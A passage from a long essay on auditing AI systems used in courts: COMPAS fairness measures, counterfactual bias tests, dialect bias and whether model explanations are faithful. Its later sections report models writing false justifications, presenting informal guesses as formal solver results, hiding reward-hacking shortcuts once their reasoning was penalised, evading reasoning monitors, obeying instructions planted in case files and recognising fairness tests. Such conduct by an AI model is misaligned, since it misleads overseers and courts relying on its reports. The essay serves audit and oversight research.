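The equation follows from counting. The score correctly flags a share 1−FNR of the people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two gives the number of wrong flags per reoffender. Multiplying that by p/(1−p), the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, gives the number of wrong flags per *non*-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

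A score could have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 people reoffend. The score flags 30 of them and misses 20. Those 30 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 50 people in total, 20 of them wrongly. Group A has 50 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

In group B, only 30 people reoffend. The score flags 18 of them, along with 12 of the 70 people who don't reoffend, so 18 of its 30 flags are correct and its false positive rate is about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

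The conflict would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate, or if the score never flagged anyone wrongly. Neither was true in Broward County. When neither is true, a developer can equalise some of the quantities only by letting another differ. Suppose the developer of the score above wants to lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 60%. The score would then miss about 37 of group A's 50 reoffenders. Chouldechova estimated that a similar change to COMPAS would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%.

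The developer could instead give both groups the same error rates and let the reliability of a flag differ. With a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, a flag would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. The developer could move towards equal error rates by setting a higher cut-off for group A. But then a court might jail a member of group B with a score of 6 and release a member of group A with the same score. Under the test for direct discrimination that Winter describes, the court would be discriminating against group B.

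### Choosing a measure

An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The case for equal false positive rates is clearest from the defendant's side. Suppose a court jails everyone the score flags and releases everyone else. The gap in false positive rates is then the gap in how often people who would not have reoffended go to jail. By ProPublica's figures, a black defendant who would not have reoffended would have been 1.9 times as likely to be jailed under that policy as a white one. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among people with few earlier offences and among those facing only minor charges.

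But a false positive rate can fall without the court treating anyone better. Suppose police start arresting members of group A for trivial offences, which adds 50 people who don't reoffend and whom the score doesn't flag. The same 20 people are still wrongly flagged, but the group now has 100 non-reoffenders instead of 50, so the rate drops from 40% to 20%. An auditor who looked only at this rate would report a large improvement. For reasons like this, equal PPV across groups may be a better guide to whether a judge can interpret a flag without considering the person's group.

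The right measure also depends on what the court does with a flag. Chouldechova notes that US federal probation officers use one risk score to direct efforts at reducing risk, so that a high score can bring help. A false positive then wastes some of an officer's time, while a false negative leaves someone without support, and an auditor would have reason to care more about the second. (Amsterdam's officials had to weigh errors in a similar way when they tested a model for detecting welfare fraud.)

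A score can pass a test of predictive parity by race and fail the same test by sex, so auditors who have chosen a measure still have to decide which groups to compare. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that black and white defendants it flagged were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS designed for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

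The bail court should make these choices before the audit begins and give its reasons. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results can probably find one that the system passes and another that it fails.

### What arrest records leave out

All the figures so far use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Many offenders go unidentified, and some of the people police arrest are innocent. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova. Some defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may well have reoffended without getting caught.

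This matters more when police catch offenders from some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose a score treats groups C and D identically. In each group, 50 of 100 people commit another crime, and the score flags 30 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. Police catch 80% of the offenders in group C but only 40% in group D, whether or not the score flagged them. An auditor who has only arrest records will count the flagged offenders whom police didn't catch as false positives. She'll calculate a false positive rate of 27% for group C and 35% for group D, and report that the score is unfair to group D.

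The same arithmetic can hide real unfairness. If police watch a neighbourhood closely, they will tend to arrest more of its residents, which makes high scores there look more accurate than they are. An auditor could reduce the problem by counting only violent crimes, which more often lead to an arrest. However, violent reoffending is much rarer, so she would have fewer cases. COMPAS also predicted it badly, since only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

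Detention removes another part of the evidence. If the court jails Ames until his trial, nobody will learn whether he would have come to his hearing. In part of its analysis, ProPublica left out the time people spent in custody, which accounts for short stays in jail but can't show what someone would have done if released. The people judges release despite a high score are not a representative sample of everyone with a high score, because a judge may have released them for something she saw in court that isn't in the data. The more closely judges follow the system, the fewer high-risk defendants they will release, and the less an auditor can learn about whether the system was right.

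Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, an auditor can estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the auditor can use their behaviour as evidence about similar defendants who stayed in jail. This method gives no estimate for the kind of defendant whom every judge detains.

The COMPAS audit has a more basic gap for Ames. It's unclear from his file whether he'll turn up to court, and ProPublica didn't analyse the separate COMPAS score for that risk.

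### Changing one fact in the file

A counterfactual test avoids many of these problems because the auditor only compares the system's answers to two versions of a file and doesn't need to know what any defendant did later. Researchers have used this method on language models acting as judges.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such test in *LLMs on Trial*. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and drew up 65 labels for facts that should not affect the sentence. Some described the defendant or victim, such as sex, wealth or ethnicity. Others concerned the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Changing these facts one at a time produced 177,100 versions of the cases. The team removed cases in which a fact might legitimately matter, such as the defendant's occupation when the charge is taking bribes.

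They then asked 16 models to pass sentence and looked for three kinds of unfairness. A model was inconsistent if its answer changed when an irrelevant fact changed. It was biased if these changes pushed sentences in a particular direction, such as longer ones for men. It showed what the researchers call imbalanced inaccuracy if its sentences were further from the real ones for some groups than for others.

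Language models can give different answers to exactly the same question, so an audit needs to distinguish inconsistency from bias. If the bail system recommends jail for Ames and release for an otherwise identical defendant of another ethnicity, the difference may be due to chance. To test for bias, Hu and colleagues compared each case with its own altered versions and checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction across many cases. They also allowed for the number of tests, because with 96 comparisons per model and a lenient threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would make nine or ten look like bias.

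Of the 15 models tested with randomness set to its minimum, 14 had more biased results than chance could explain. On average, changing an irrelevant fact altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of the 13 models for which the researchers report it, while the victim's age had a significant effect in only one model. Models were generally more lenient to women where the defendant's sex mattered, and tended to be harsher on defendants with a rural household registration where that mattered. Earlier studies had found both patterns in human judges' decisions.

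The models whose sentences came closest to the real ones tended to be the most biased, probably because a model that learns to imitate judges also learns their prejudices. If so, a court that chose its system by accuracy alone could end up with one of the least fair. Raising the randomness setting reduced the number of significant biases, but Hu and colleagues suspect that the extra noise only hid them. An auditor should therefore test the bail system at the settings the court uses and run each file many times.

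None of the models was close to usable. The sentences they gave differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. Most were small or medium-sized models that don't reason before answering. Stronger models might do better, though DeepSeek's reasoning model was not significantly fairer. Among the models tested, newer and larger ones were no less biased than older and smaller ones.

### Two parents in a Czech divorce

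A smaller experiment shows how important it is to design the comparison well. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how a divorcing couple should divide the care of their children under Czech law, which favours neither sex. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers assigned one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence, to one parent or the other and ran each combination 20 times. After they removed incomplete answers, 2,494 remained.

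The table gives the average share of the children's time that each model awarded to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but this alone doesn't prove that her sex was the reason. In both versions the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less, and either fact could affect a custody decision. The neutral labels help separate these influences. Llama 3.3 gave Eve three points more than Adam and Parent2 three points more than Parent1, so the names seem to have made no difference overall. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap grew from about 3 points with neutral labels to nearly 18 with names.

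Some of the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are strange enough to need checking. When Eve was violent towards her husband, the model gave her 67.9% of the children's time on average. When Parent2 was the violent one, it gave that parent 30%. The model may sometimes have listed the two shares in the wrong order when the file contained names, but this would be hard to check now because the researchers' script generally saved only the extracted figures. An auditor of the bail system should keep every answer in full.

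Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and didn't test them for statistical significance. A stronger design would also swap the parents' roles, so that Adam took parental leave in half the files.

Even a well-designed counterfactual test can miss indirect discrimination through Ames's postcode, though it can show that his ethnicity doesn't directly affect the recommendation. A model that detects that the paired files are a test might also give fairer recommendations than it does in court. The auditor also has to decide how to reveal a characteristic, because a model may be unaffected by the word "black" and still react to other signs of a defendant's race.

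### Bias that appears only through dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, demonstrated this with African American English, a dialect that many black Americans speak. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. In the AI version, a model reads a tweet in African American English or standard American English and then judges the writer. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its standard counterpart begins "I am so happy", and neither mentions race.

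The team tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they told the models that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and showed them only a text by the defendant. The models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of standard English.

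These figures don't predict how a real system would behave, because no court would convict anyone based on a tweet. The more important result for auditors is that direct questions did not reveal the models' prejudice. Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". When dialect was the only clue to the speaker's race, the adjectives they associated most strongly with the speaker were all negative, such as "lazy".

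Training seems to have produced this contrast. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give the kind of answers people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with an earlier model that hadn't had this training. They found that the training improved the model's statements about African Americans but had no clear effect on its associations with their dialect. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

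Later experiments also found dialect bias, but their results differ on how it compares with bias when the group is named. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. Tweets in African American English again got worse ratings. The differences were mostly small to moderate when a model saw one tweet at a time, but they grew when it saw both dialect versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A bail system might therefore pass a bias test when it assesses defendants one by one but fail when it ranks them, for instance to allocate limited places in a supervision programme.

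Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work, but they named a dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a race. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race without thinking about dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from one model, Llama 3.1, by training it to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The gap shrank for about half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets separately, but grew for eight of them when it compared tweets side by side. An auditor who recommends this kind of training would need to repeat the whole test afterwards in every format the court uses.

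A language model may also be prejudiced without the prejudice changing any of its answers. Before a model writes a word, it calculates a probability for each word that could come next. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used these probabilities to study ten models that anyone can download. They gave the models 260 statements in four kinds of English and measured how likely each model was to continue with a favourable or unfavourable adjective about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. In all ten models, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin had more negative associations than standard American English.

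Nigerian Standard English, the variety that educated Nigerians use in formal settings, had a different pattern. The models favoured it over standard American English when assessing tenants but penalised it when the relationship was closer, as between roommates. So an auditor can't assume that a result for one dialect, or one kind of decision, will hold for another. (A language model produced the Nigerian versions of the statements, and two native speakers checked them, so they may not fully reflect how Nigerians write.)

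Abdullah and Orji didn't examine whether these associations change actual housing decisions. A small difference in probability might never change a recommendation, or might change it only in the closest cases. An auditor who could see the bail system's probabilities would have some warning of which cases those are, but she may not be able to see them. OpenAI's restrictions on access to GPT-4 often prevented Hofmann and colleagues from obtaining the probabilities they wanted, so they had to modify their method for some experiments.

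## Whether the stated reasons produced the decision

Even if the bail system passes every test of its outcomes, an auditor may want to know why it recommended detaining Ames. The easiest way to find out is to read the system's explanation. That works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation, which is the third premise of the argument for auditing.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

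An explanation is faithful if its stated reasons match the actual reasons for the decision. Readers easily mistake plausibility or legal correctness for faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and legally correct if the law it cites exists and applies to the facts.

Suppose the system writes that the statute allows detention when a defendant is unlikely to return to court, and that Ames has missed a hearing. A lawyer checks the statute and the court record and finds both statements true. But if the system recommends detention for everyone from Ames's postcode, whether or not they have missed a hearing, the explanation is unfaithful, even though it is plausible and legally correct. A system that gave Ames's postcode as its reason might be faithful, but no court could accept that reason. When the lawyers in Namazov and colleagues' experiment rejected the passages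 that seemed to drive a model's predictions, they were judging the passages as legal reasons, so the model may still have relied on them.

Nobody can tell just by reading an explanation whether the stated reasons produced the answer, so researchers change something in the question and check how the model responds. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

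An explanation that leaves out a hint isn't always unfaithful. Exame also reports a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. Because Ames has no fixed address, the bail system might write that he has "weak ties to the area." An auditor searching for the word "address" would wrongly conclude that the system had hidden this factor.

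### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Unlike a hint in an exam question, a statute belongs in a legal explanation. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the law a model cites affects its verdict.

They illustrate the method with an invented case in which prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without his consent. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then decides whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times and changes only the article number in its explanation, the cited article probably made no difference to its decision.

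Sadhu and colleagues applied the same idea to four kinds of task. The first used real cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In the second, the model had to decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion belonged to a given area of law, and in the third, whether a confidentiality agreement contained a given obligation. In the fourth, the model received an excerpt from a US judgment and five possible statements of what an earlier case had decided. For this task, the researchers left the question unchanged and replaced the name of the earlier case with "Doe v. Roe".

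Some of these results are hard to interpret because the same answer can be right both times. If the facts violate neither article, a model that applies the law correctly will answer "no violation" twice. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the right answer differs, such as those where the court found a violation of only one of the two articles. Such a model must change its verdict in all of these cases.

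The table shows how often the verdict changed, from the least responsive model to the most responsive.

| Task | What the researchers swapped | Cases of all kinds | Cases where the right answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Supreme Court | Criminal procedure for economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Contracts | One obligation for another | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
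| Precedents | Case name for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their explanations. They were told to name one, and usually in their first sentence they repeated it from the question. An auditor who only checked for correct citations would give nearly full marks whether or not the law had affected the outcome.

The last column, for cases where the right answer differs, is more informative. A perfect model would score 100% there, and a model that guessed each answer at random would score about 50%. An unchanged verdict in these cases shows that one of the model's two answers was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the article. The model may have considered Article 3 and read it too broadly. The results for precedents are even weaker evidence, because the excerpt may contain everything needed to choose the right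 answer. If it does, a good lawyer wouldn't change her answer either if somebody replaced the name of the case.

Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with the law. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without altering its meaning, five of the models changed 14% to 23% of their verdicts in the human rights cases. They also replaced Article 3 with a placeholder that has no legal standing, and two of the five models changed their verdicts more often for the placeholder than for the real article.

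Most comparisons in the experiment used only 30 cases per model, so the true rate for the model that scored 58.6% could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 76%. The seven models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Within that range, size didn't solve the problem, as the largest model changed its verdict in only 40% of the human rights cases. A model trained specifically for legal reasoning did no better overall than the others.

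Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find the point at which each model settled on its answer, by converting its internal state at the end of each sentence into a provisional verdict. In the human rights cases, the models mentioned the article again at or after that point in only 20% to 70% of explanations. This is consistent with a model naming the law first because it has to, then deciding mainly from the facts. But a model could use the article without naming it again, and the researchers didn't test this by altering anything inside the models, so they make no claim about what caused the verdicts. In a separate test, when the case facts contained a planted instruction to give a particular verdict, the models often gave it. This matters in court because the parties write much of the file and could add such instructions.

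An auditor could adapt the method to bail. She would give the system Ames's file twice, once asking whether he is likely to miss court and once whether he is a danger to the public. A missed hearing is evidence that he might miss court again, but it provides very little evidence that he is dangerous. If the system recommends detention both times because of the missed hearing, she has good reason to distrust its legal explanations.

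### Formal reasoning that never took place

When an explanation describes a procedure, an auditor can check it by carrying out the procedure herself. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) did this with formal logic in *Know Your Limits*.

The researchers gave five models a clause from a confidentiality agreement and a claim about it. The models translated both into logical formulas. A program called a solver then tested whether the claim followed from the clause, meaning that the clause couldn't be true while the claim was false. One clause allows a company to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer would probably infer that the company can't use it for purposes that the agreement doesn't mention. This doesn't follow logically, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

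Unstated assumptions like this one were common. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from an existing collection by the strict standard, 89 moved from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither".

The researchers also told the models to classify the claims by running the solver on the formulas. Often a model reported that a claim followed from the clause, or contradicted it, when the solver found neither. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had reasoned informally and presented the answer as a formal result, a practice they call scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when the researchers excluded invalid inputs. These figures would miss any case where a model guessed the solver's answer correctly.

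The informal answers were more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.0% of classifications right when it reported the result itself, compared with 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver on its formulas. One reason is that models often made mistakes when translating into formulas, and the solver couldn't correct them. An auditor who checked only the answers would therefore have preferred the version in which the model didn't do what it said. That could become a problem if a defendant's lawyer asked to see the proof.

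In a bail case, the system might write that it added up the points in the county's risk formula and got 7. If the auditor adds them up and gets 4, she has found an unfaithful explanation without knowing anything about the model's internal workings.

### True reasons that leave something out

Language models also write explanations for decisions made by other systems. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family who apply for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the $100,000 limit, and they own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough to reject them under the rules. Google's Gemma-4-12B cited the right regulation but explained only that their assets were too high. If the family spent the money and applied again, the agency would reject them because of the house.

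An explanation can be true and still not tell a family enough to change the outcome. To do that, it has to mention at least one fact from every reason that is sufficient on its own for the decision. Arunkumar V built simplified versions of seven rule systems, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. In six of the seven systems, when several reasons applied, citing only one almost never gave people a way to succeed.

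Ordinary checks missed this failure. Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would have left the person still rejected after they fixed everything mentioned. Arunkumar V measured how often a check would rank a useful explanation above a useless one, where chance is 50%. Checking whether the explanation gave a true reason scored 49%. Three language models acting as graders scored 56% to 62% when asked whether the reasons were correct. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, scored 97% when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

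The strongest models mentioned enough facts in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons for rejection, compared with 23% to 70% for the smaller open models. Even the strongest models averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to list every rule that led to the rejection helped considerably, and a court could do this at almost no cost.

The same problem can mislead an auditor who tests reasons by removing them. Suppose the bail system detains anyone who has missed a hearing and anyone without a fixed address. The auditor deletes Ames's missed hearing from the file, and the system still recommends detention. She restores it and gives him an address, with the same result. Each fact was enough by itself to detain him, so removing only one makes it look irrelevant. The system recommends release only when she removes both. A counterfactual test of stated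 reasons should therefore change them in combination as well as one at a time.

These rule systems are much simpler than a real bail decision. The models were also given the rules and asked to explain somebody else's decision, which should be easier than explaining their own.

### When training rewards good-looking reasons

Developers could try to improve explanations by rewarding good ones during training, but Google accidentally discovered in a training run how this can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

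Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Google penalises this. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

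If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from 11 to about 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged progress by how often the model mentioned shortcuts in its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

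An audit can create the same pressure without anyone intending it. Suppose an auditor reads a thousand of the bail system's explanations and fails the system because 80 of them mention the defendant's neighbourhood. The developer retrains the system until its explanations stop mentioning neighbourhoods, and it passes the next audit. The system may still be using the neighbourhood without mentioning it. The auditor can check by changing the neighbourhood in the files and seeing whether the recommendations change. She should do this whenever an improper reason disappears from a system's explanations after retraining. If the developer trains the system directly on her grades, its explanations become less useful as evidence at the next audit.

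Google tries to avoid this. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report, quotes Google's statement that it doesn't train directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. thezvi also concludes that Argon can often get past such monitors, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. Hard tasks seem to force a model to write down more of what it is doing. A model may be able to produce a bail recommendation without writing down everything that influenced it, because the task may be easy enough.

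A persuasive explanation can also make an auditor worse at spotting a violation. Exame describes a simulated security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of another model's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the checker got worse, and in other experiments reading the reasoning sometimes helped. Until someone knows which result applies to bail, an auditor could have one person assess the recommendation without the explanation and another assess it with the explanation.

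### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal workings could try to do without its explanations by using interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they produce its answers. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used it to audit how one small model responds to moral questions.

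Dasdan and colleagues gave the model 54 prompts, including policy questions, role-play scenarios and 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. For each prompt, a tool called Transluce listed the most active neurons, which are small units inside the model whose activity rises for certain kinds of text. Transluce also provides a description of each neuron, written by another AI system from examples of text that activate it. The researchers used a fixed rule to decide which descriptions concerned ethics.

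About 5% of the listed neurons did. The first of these typically ranked third for the trolley problems and ninth for the policy questions and role-play scenarios. Many of the most active neurons seemed to respond to the setting instead. When the researchers replaced the usual lever with a different mechanism, neurons for words related to the new mechanism moved up the list. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11.

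Dasdan and colleagues explain that their study doesn't show that ethics plays only a small part in the model's answers. Judging a medical dilemma well requires medical knowledge, so active medical neurons may be part of good moral reasoning. A highly active ethics neuron may also have no effect on the verdict. The researchers didn't measure which neurons caused the verdicts. They also didn't check the descriptions against these prompts, kept only one response per prompt, and couldn't separate activity caused by reading the dilemma from activity while the model wrote its answer.

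To learn what caused a verdict, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by suppressing one or more neurons and checking whether the verdict changes. Dasdan and colleagues cite earlier studies that intervened in similar ways. In one, Yu and colleagues found directions in several models' internal activity that corresponded to moral concerns, and could change the models' answers by strengthening or weakening those directions.

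For the bail system, this would work like a counterfactual test inside the model. The auditor would find the internal activity that represents a defendant's ethnicity, suppress it, and run Ames's file again. If the recommendation changed from detention to release, she would have evidence that his ethnicity had affected it, even if his file never stated it and the system had inferred it from his name and postcode. She would also need to suppress unrelated activity for comparison, because damaging almost any part of a model can change its answers.

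Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard that a model would meet if the internal features that carry morally relevant information cause its moral conclusions, and still do so when the wording of the case changes. Nobody has shown that a system used in court meets this standard. For now, an auditor would do better to treat a list of active neurons as a source of ideas for counterfactual tests than as an explanation of a decision.

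### The comparison with human judges

Defenders of AI can reply that a court demanding faithful explanations from a machine would be holding it to a standard that its own judges don't meet. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt argue that people reach moral conclusions by fast intuition and rationalise them afterwards. In Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes experiment, the federal judges' written reasons left out the sympathy that had influenced their rulings.

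Courts attach consequences to a judge's stated reasons, and these apply even if she wrote the reasons after making up her mind. Courts therefore don't depend on the reasons being an accurate account of her thoughts, though it is fair to criticize anyone who says that judges' reasons are trustworthy because they are sincere.

A higher court can overturn a decision on appeal if its written grounds are bad, whatever the judge's private motives were. A judge who dislikes Ames therefore needs a lawful ground for jailing him, and some case files don't contain one. The same protection applies to AI if the judge adopts the system's reasons as her own. It will be weaker if the system can write a plausible justification for either result, as the models in Anthropic's experiment often did for wrong answers.

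Precedent ties a judge's reasons to later cases. If she releases Ames because a hospital stay excuses a missed hearing, the next defendant who was in hospital can quote her decision, and she will have to release him too or explain the difference. The bail system's explanation for Ames has no effect on its next recommendation unless someone includes it in the next file. An auditor can partly make up for this by treating each stated reason as a rule. If the system's stated reason is that a hospital stay excuses a missed hearing, the auditor can collect 200 files with hospital stays and count how often the recommendations follow that rule.

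Lawyers generally can't cross-examine a judge about her ruling, but they can cross-examine the witnesses whose evidence she relies on. A system that advises on bail is more like an expert witness than a judge. Ames's lawyer could ask a human expert whether the doctor's letter would have changed his assessment, and confront him with a report in which he reached the opposite conclusion on similar facts. The expert would answer under oath and have a reputation to lose. A language model has neither constraint, and if the lawyer asks it the same question, she gets another explanation that may be no more faithful than the first.

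But with the model, she can add the letter to the file and rerun the assessment as many times as she likes. The expert can only predict what he would have concluded, whereas rerunning the model shows what it recommends. In this respect a machine's reasons are easier to test than a person's, provided that the court gives her access and time. A court that accepts the written explanation without such tests gives up this advantage, and has none of the safeguards that make a judge's reasons useful.

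A model's hidden biases also operate on a larger scale than one judge's, because they affect defendants in every court that uses the model. An appeal sends a judge's case to other judges with different dislikes, but having a second model review the first may not help much, since the UK institute warns that models from the same family can have similar blind spots.

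## Whether behaviour under audit predicts behaviour in use

An auditor examines some of the bail system's recommendations, but the court relies on all of them, including those the system will make next year. The fourth premise of the argument for auditing is that the system will treat defendants outside the audit as it treated the ones in the auditor's files.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of last year's recommendations at random and finds no violation of the court's standard. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 clean files is (1−p)^300, or about 5% when p is 1%. So the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper bound as 3/n after n clean files.

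If the system makes 100,000 recommendations a year, a 1% rate means 1,000 violations. There may have been none, but the audit can't rule out 1,000. To bring the bound down to ten violations a year, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean files. The calculation assumes she recognises every violation she reads. If she misses half, the bound doubles to 2%.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 5% of defendants are homeless, like Ames, 300 random files will contain about 15 of them. Fifteen clean files only show that the rate for homeless defendants is below about 18%, which could mean as many as 900 violations a year among 5,000 people. The auditor could draw 300 files from homeless defendants alone, but she would first have to suspect that homelessness matters. A situation that comes up once in 1,000 files, such as a defendant who missed court because another county was holding him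 in jail, has a 74% chance of not appearing in her original sample.

### When the files or the model change

Even this bound applies only to files like the ones she sampled. It may no longer hold if the court extends the system from theft to domestic violence, or if the police start using a different arrest form. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges the same difficulty with the company's own monitoring: changes in users, tasks and settings make models hard to compare, and rare failures may take a long time to show up.

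The model can also change after an audit. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had already tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge when Google withdrew it. They had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro for their follow-up experiments, and reran the original prompts on it to make the comparison valid. A court could face the same problem. The Los Angeles court's drafting tool combines models from three companies, and an audit of the tool loses some of its value whenever one of those companies replaces a model.

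Rerunning old files is a sensible precaution for courts too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar method for chatbots, in which researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details and have the new model respond. For bail, the auditor would run last year's files through the new version before the court switched to it. If 400 of the 100,000 recommendations changed, she could read all 400. The files should be recent because older ones may not reveal the failures that occur in current use, as OpenAI notes about public chatbot conversations.

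### Audits that shape their own results

Earlier audits have produced conflicting results on whether language models favour or penalise minority applicants. The format of the question may be one reason. In a study of charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study put 12 fictional files in each field under 40 names chosen to signal race and sex, then sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each request asked a model to rate one person from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four people.

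The reversal didn't appear. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. Black applicants got slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points, about half the advantage in the charity study.

The models nearly always recognised an obvious test. Some ranking requests contained the same file four times, under names from four racial groups. When the researchers later showed a model one of these requests and asked its purpose, the model picked "fairness test" from a list every time and gave that kind of answer in its own words 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four people equal every time, as they did when the files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. People with identical files should tie, so these rankings don't show how a model treats applicants whose files differ, as those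 of real applicants do.

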